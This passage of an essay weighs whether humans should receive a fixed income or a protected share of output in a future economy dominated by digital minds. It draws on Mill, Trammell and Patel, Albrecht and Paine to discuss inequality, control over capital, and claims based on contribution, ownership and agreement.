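John Stuart Mill would have seen little hardship in an income that never grew. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he wrote that the stationary state, in which capital and population stop growing, would be a considerable improvement on the whole, though other economists of his time dreaded it. He disliked a society in which people elbow one another to get ahead. He thought rich countries needed a better distribution of wealth and slower population growth more than they needed more output. People could then, he thought, turn to improving how they lived.

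But in Mill's ideal state everyone is stationary. Nobody is poor, nobody wants to be richer, and nobody has "any reason to fear being thrust back" by others pushing forward. Humans on a fixed amount would be stationary while the economy doubled about every 20 months and the population doubled every year. Mill gives them a reason to be satisfied with $100,000, but not a reason to feel safe.

On Frankfurt's view, unlike Mill's, it can be reasonable to be content while others keep growing richer. The blogger Zvi agrees in *Dos Capital*, saying he would gladly accept a thousand times what he has now and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees and thinks it would be hard to justify the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies, even if everyone else had $10 million a year.

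Adam Smith thought that growth itself made people happier, and he called a growing society cheerful and a stationary one dull. In 1973 the economist Albert Hirschman explained why people can at first be pleased by growth that reaches only others. Drivers stuck in a two-lane tunnel are glad to see the other lane start moving, because they expect their own turn to come. If it never does, they become furious and may cross the line between the lanes. Humans on a fixed income would know from the start that growth will not raise it. They might not mind if they did not compare themselves with digital minds.

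Benjamin Friedman's *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) adds that people judge their lives partly against their own past. He argues that when most people are better off than they used to be, they worry less about their neighbours and are more tolerant and generous. This is a good argument against an income that never rises, but a small annual rise would be enough to meet it. If the floor rose 2% a year, it would reach about $149,000 per person after 20 years and take about 0.00045% of output.

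#### Capital in a world without work

In "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition" (2024), Rudolf Laine worries about social mobility after artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any work a human can. As Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the argument, AI does all the work, including starting companies, so nobody can rise by working hard or having a good idea. Everyone also has equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes grow at the same rate, and the gaps that exist between people when AI takes over become permanent.

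Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect the gaps to widen. Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth naturally concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. But robots that can do every job would stay useful however many there were. Returns would no longer fall in this way, and the share of income going to owners of capital, historically 20 to 40%, would approach 100%.

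Trammell and Patel agree that inequality could level off if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks. They suggest it would do so at an income Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But they expect the rich to keep saving more and to have access to private investments closed to everyone else. New fortunes would no longer displace old ones, because the entrepreneurs would be machines that the rich own and bequeath. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to pair underused workers with imported equipment. They conclude that, without unprecedented philanthropy, only a global and highly progressive tax on capital or its income could contain the inequality.

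Their argument also shows why giving humans capital once differs from guaranteeing them a share of output. Suppose humans own 1% of all capital, every investment returns 50% a year, and digital minds reinvest everything. If humans spend a fifth of their return, their capital grows by 40% a year. After 20 years they own about 0.25% of the total, and their share keeps falling as long as they spend a larger fraction of their return than digital minds do.

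In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that Trammell and Patel have jumped to an extreme case. Labour's share of income reaches zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for workers, or if capital keeps accumulating forever without its return falling below what savers demand. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because each new generation of AI makes the last one obsolete and investors want compensation for the loss. Capital's share might rise to 60 or 70% and stop there, and a tax on capital would then reduce wages.

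That objection is reasonable when all the workers are human, and Albrecht holds their number fixed. If digital minds count as workers, labour's share could stay at 40% while almost none of it went to humans, who would be one worker in a thousand at the start of the example and about one in a billion after 20 years. Zvi finds a similar gap in Trammell and Patel's essay, which assumes that humans will keep owning the capital. He argues that if AIs may own property, they will end up with nearly all of it.

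People with a secure floor would not be poor in any of these futures, but they would lose the chance to change their position by their own efforts. That can matter even to someone who has enough, since ambition is often a wish to do something rather than to have more. A guaranteed share of output doesn't restore that chance. It would give every human $333 million a year without their doing anything, and none of them could rise by working.

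### Keeping the income

People who are content with their income still need to keep it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) arrange proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives them cash and very little control. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares in companies and pays out the dividends. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves. The proposal that gives them the most control would provide each citizen with a switch that could turn off some valuable piece of equipment, much as workers can withhold their labour by striking.

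The argument for wanting control is historical. Factories needed healthy, literate workers and gathered them in cities, where they could organise and strike, which may be part of why democracy and the welfare state spread. Once robots do the work, humans depend on other people's willingness to keep paying them. Trammell and Ho add that this view may be too gloomy, since rich countries already support many people whose labour isn't considered valuable.

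A share of output paid in cash is no harder to cancel than a fixed amount and, like a title to galaxies, is more tempting to cancel. After 20 years, abolishing the fixed amount would raise digital minds' incomes by about 0.0003%, while abolishing the share would raise them by 1%. But humans with the fixed amount would have almost nothing to bargain with, because their spending power relative to everyone else's would have fallen by a factor of more than 3,000. If bargaining power is the worry, they should ask for voting shares in the companies that run the power stations and data centres, which would be useful even if they paid no dividend.

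### The case against a protected share

After 20 years of the share rule, an average digital mind has $31 a year and each human has $333 million. The humans' 1% equals the total income of 85 quadrillion digital minds, or more than ten million minds per human. If some of those minds don't have enough, the rule takes resources from them and gives them to humans who have had far more than enough for years. A permit fee on computers, like the one in *AI 2040*, would be harsher still if the computers ran digital minds, because it would tax those minds for staying alive.

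Human consumption would also leave digital minds who have enough with a smaller economy. If all growth comes from reinvesting output, humans who consume 1% of output lower the growth rate from 50% to 49.5%. After 20 years the economy is about 6% smaller than it would have been, which a utilitarian would count as an enormous loss of well-being.

Humans can point out that they did not cause the poverty in this example. Digital minds' average income falls by a quarter each year because their number doubles while output grows only by half. Giving them the humans' 1% would delay the decline by about 13 days. This is a strong argument for limiting copying but a weaker one for humans keeping the money, because the minds who are short of income did not choose to be copied, and the 1% could still rescue a great many of them.

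#### Contribution

One reply is that humans earned their share by making digital minds possible. Schneier on Security's *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data* argues that AI companies would have nothing to sell without the writing and photographs they trained on. It proposes that they pay into a public fund a tiny fee for each word or pixel their systems produce. Capita's *The New Commons* adds that public money helped to build the infrastructure. Revenue from a fee per word would grow with output, so the fee would work much like the share rule.

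Humans did contribute to the first AI systems, but that contribution is a poor basis for a permanent claim to a share of output. Digital minds would produce nearly all of the later growth, and a principle that rewards contribution would give nearly all of it to them. Patents expire after about 20 years, even when an industry depends on the invention. Humans born in 2060 will have contributed nothing to the first AI systems, so they could claim a share only by inheritance. Parents contribute more to a child than anyone's photographs contributed to a language model, and we don't think they own 1% of whatever their descendants earn.

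#### Prior ownership

Humans will also own almost everything when the first digital minds appear, and might argue that they are only keeping what is theirs. This argument protects property owners rather than humans in general. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, and a cheap house is almost useless to an automated economy.

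Governments could spread the ownership first. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. But once a government has redistributed property to give every human a stake, it is hard to argue that existing property can't also be redistributed to digital minds who need it. A worse problem arises if the companies' main assets are the digital minds themselves, because the dividends would then come from the work of people who had no choice about doing it.

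In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine argued that the earth was originally the common property of the human race, and that landowners owed everyone else compensation. This argument covers people with no savings, but anyone relying on it would have to explain why the common owners are humans rather than all minds that need somewhere to live. Paine also proposed fixed payments, £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50, rather than a share of what the land produced.

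#### Agreement

An agreement avoids both problems, because humans would not need to show that they had earned the share or already owned it. It also fits pure sufficientarianism, under which breaking a promise can still be wrong. Both sides might prefer a share to a fixed amount. If paying every human $100,000 took 1% of output, a 90% fall in output would raise that to 10%, while a 1% share would still take 1%. Humans would give up some protection in a slump in exchange for gaining from any growth.

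The problem is that almost none of those who pay agreed to the deal. In the example, fewer than one in a million of the digital minds alive after 20 years existed when the two sides signed. States do bind later generations in this way. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it promised the slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's government spending, and borrowed most of the money. Taxpayers finished repaying the debt only in 2015, and some of them were descendants of the people whom those owners had enslaved. The lenders' valid contract did not make the burden fair to the people who inherited it. Because the sum was fixed, it was a trivial part of the budget by 2015, whereas Britain would still be paying if Parliament had promised the owners' heirs a percentage of national output.
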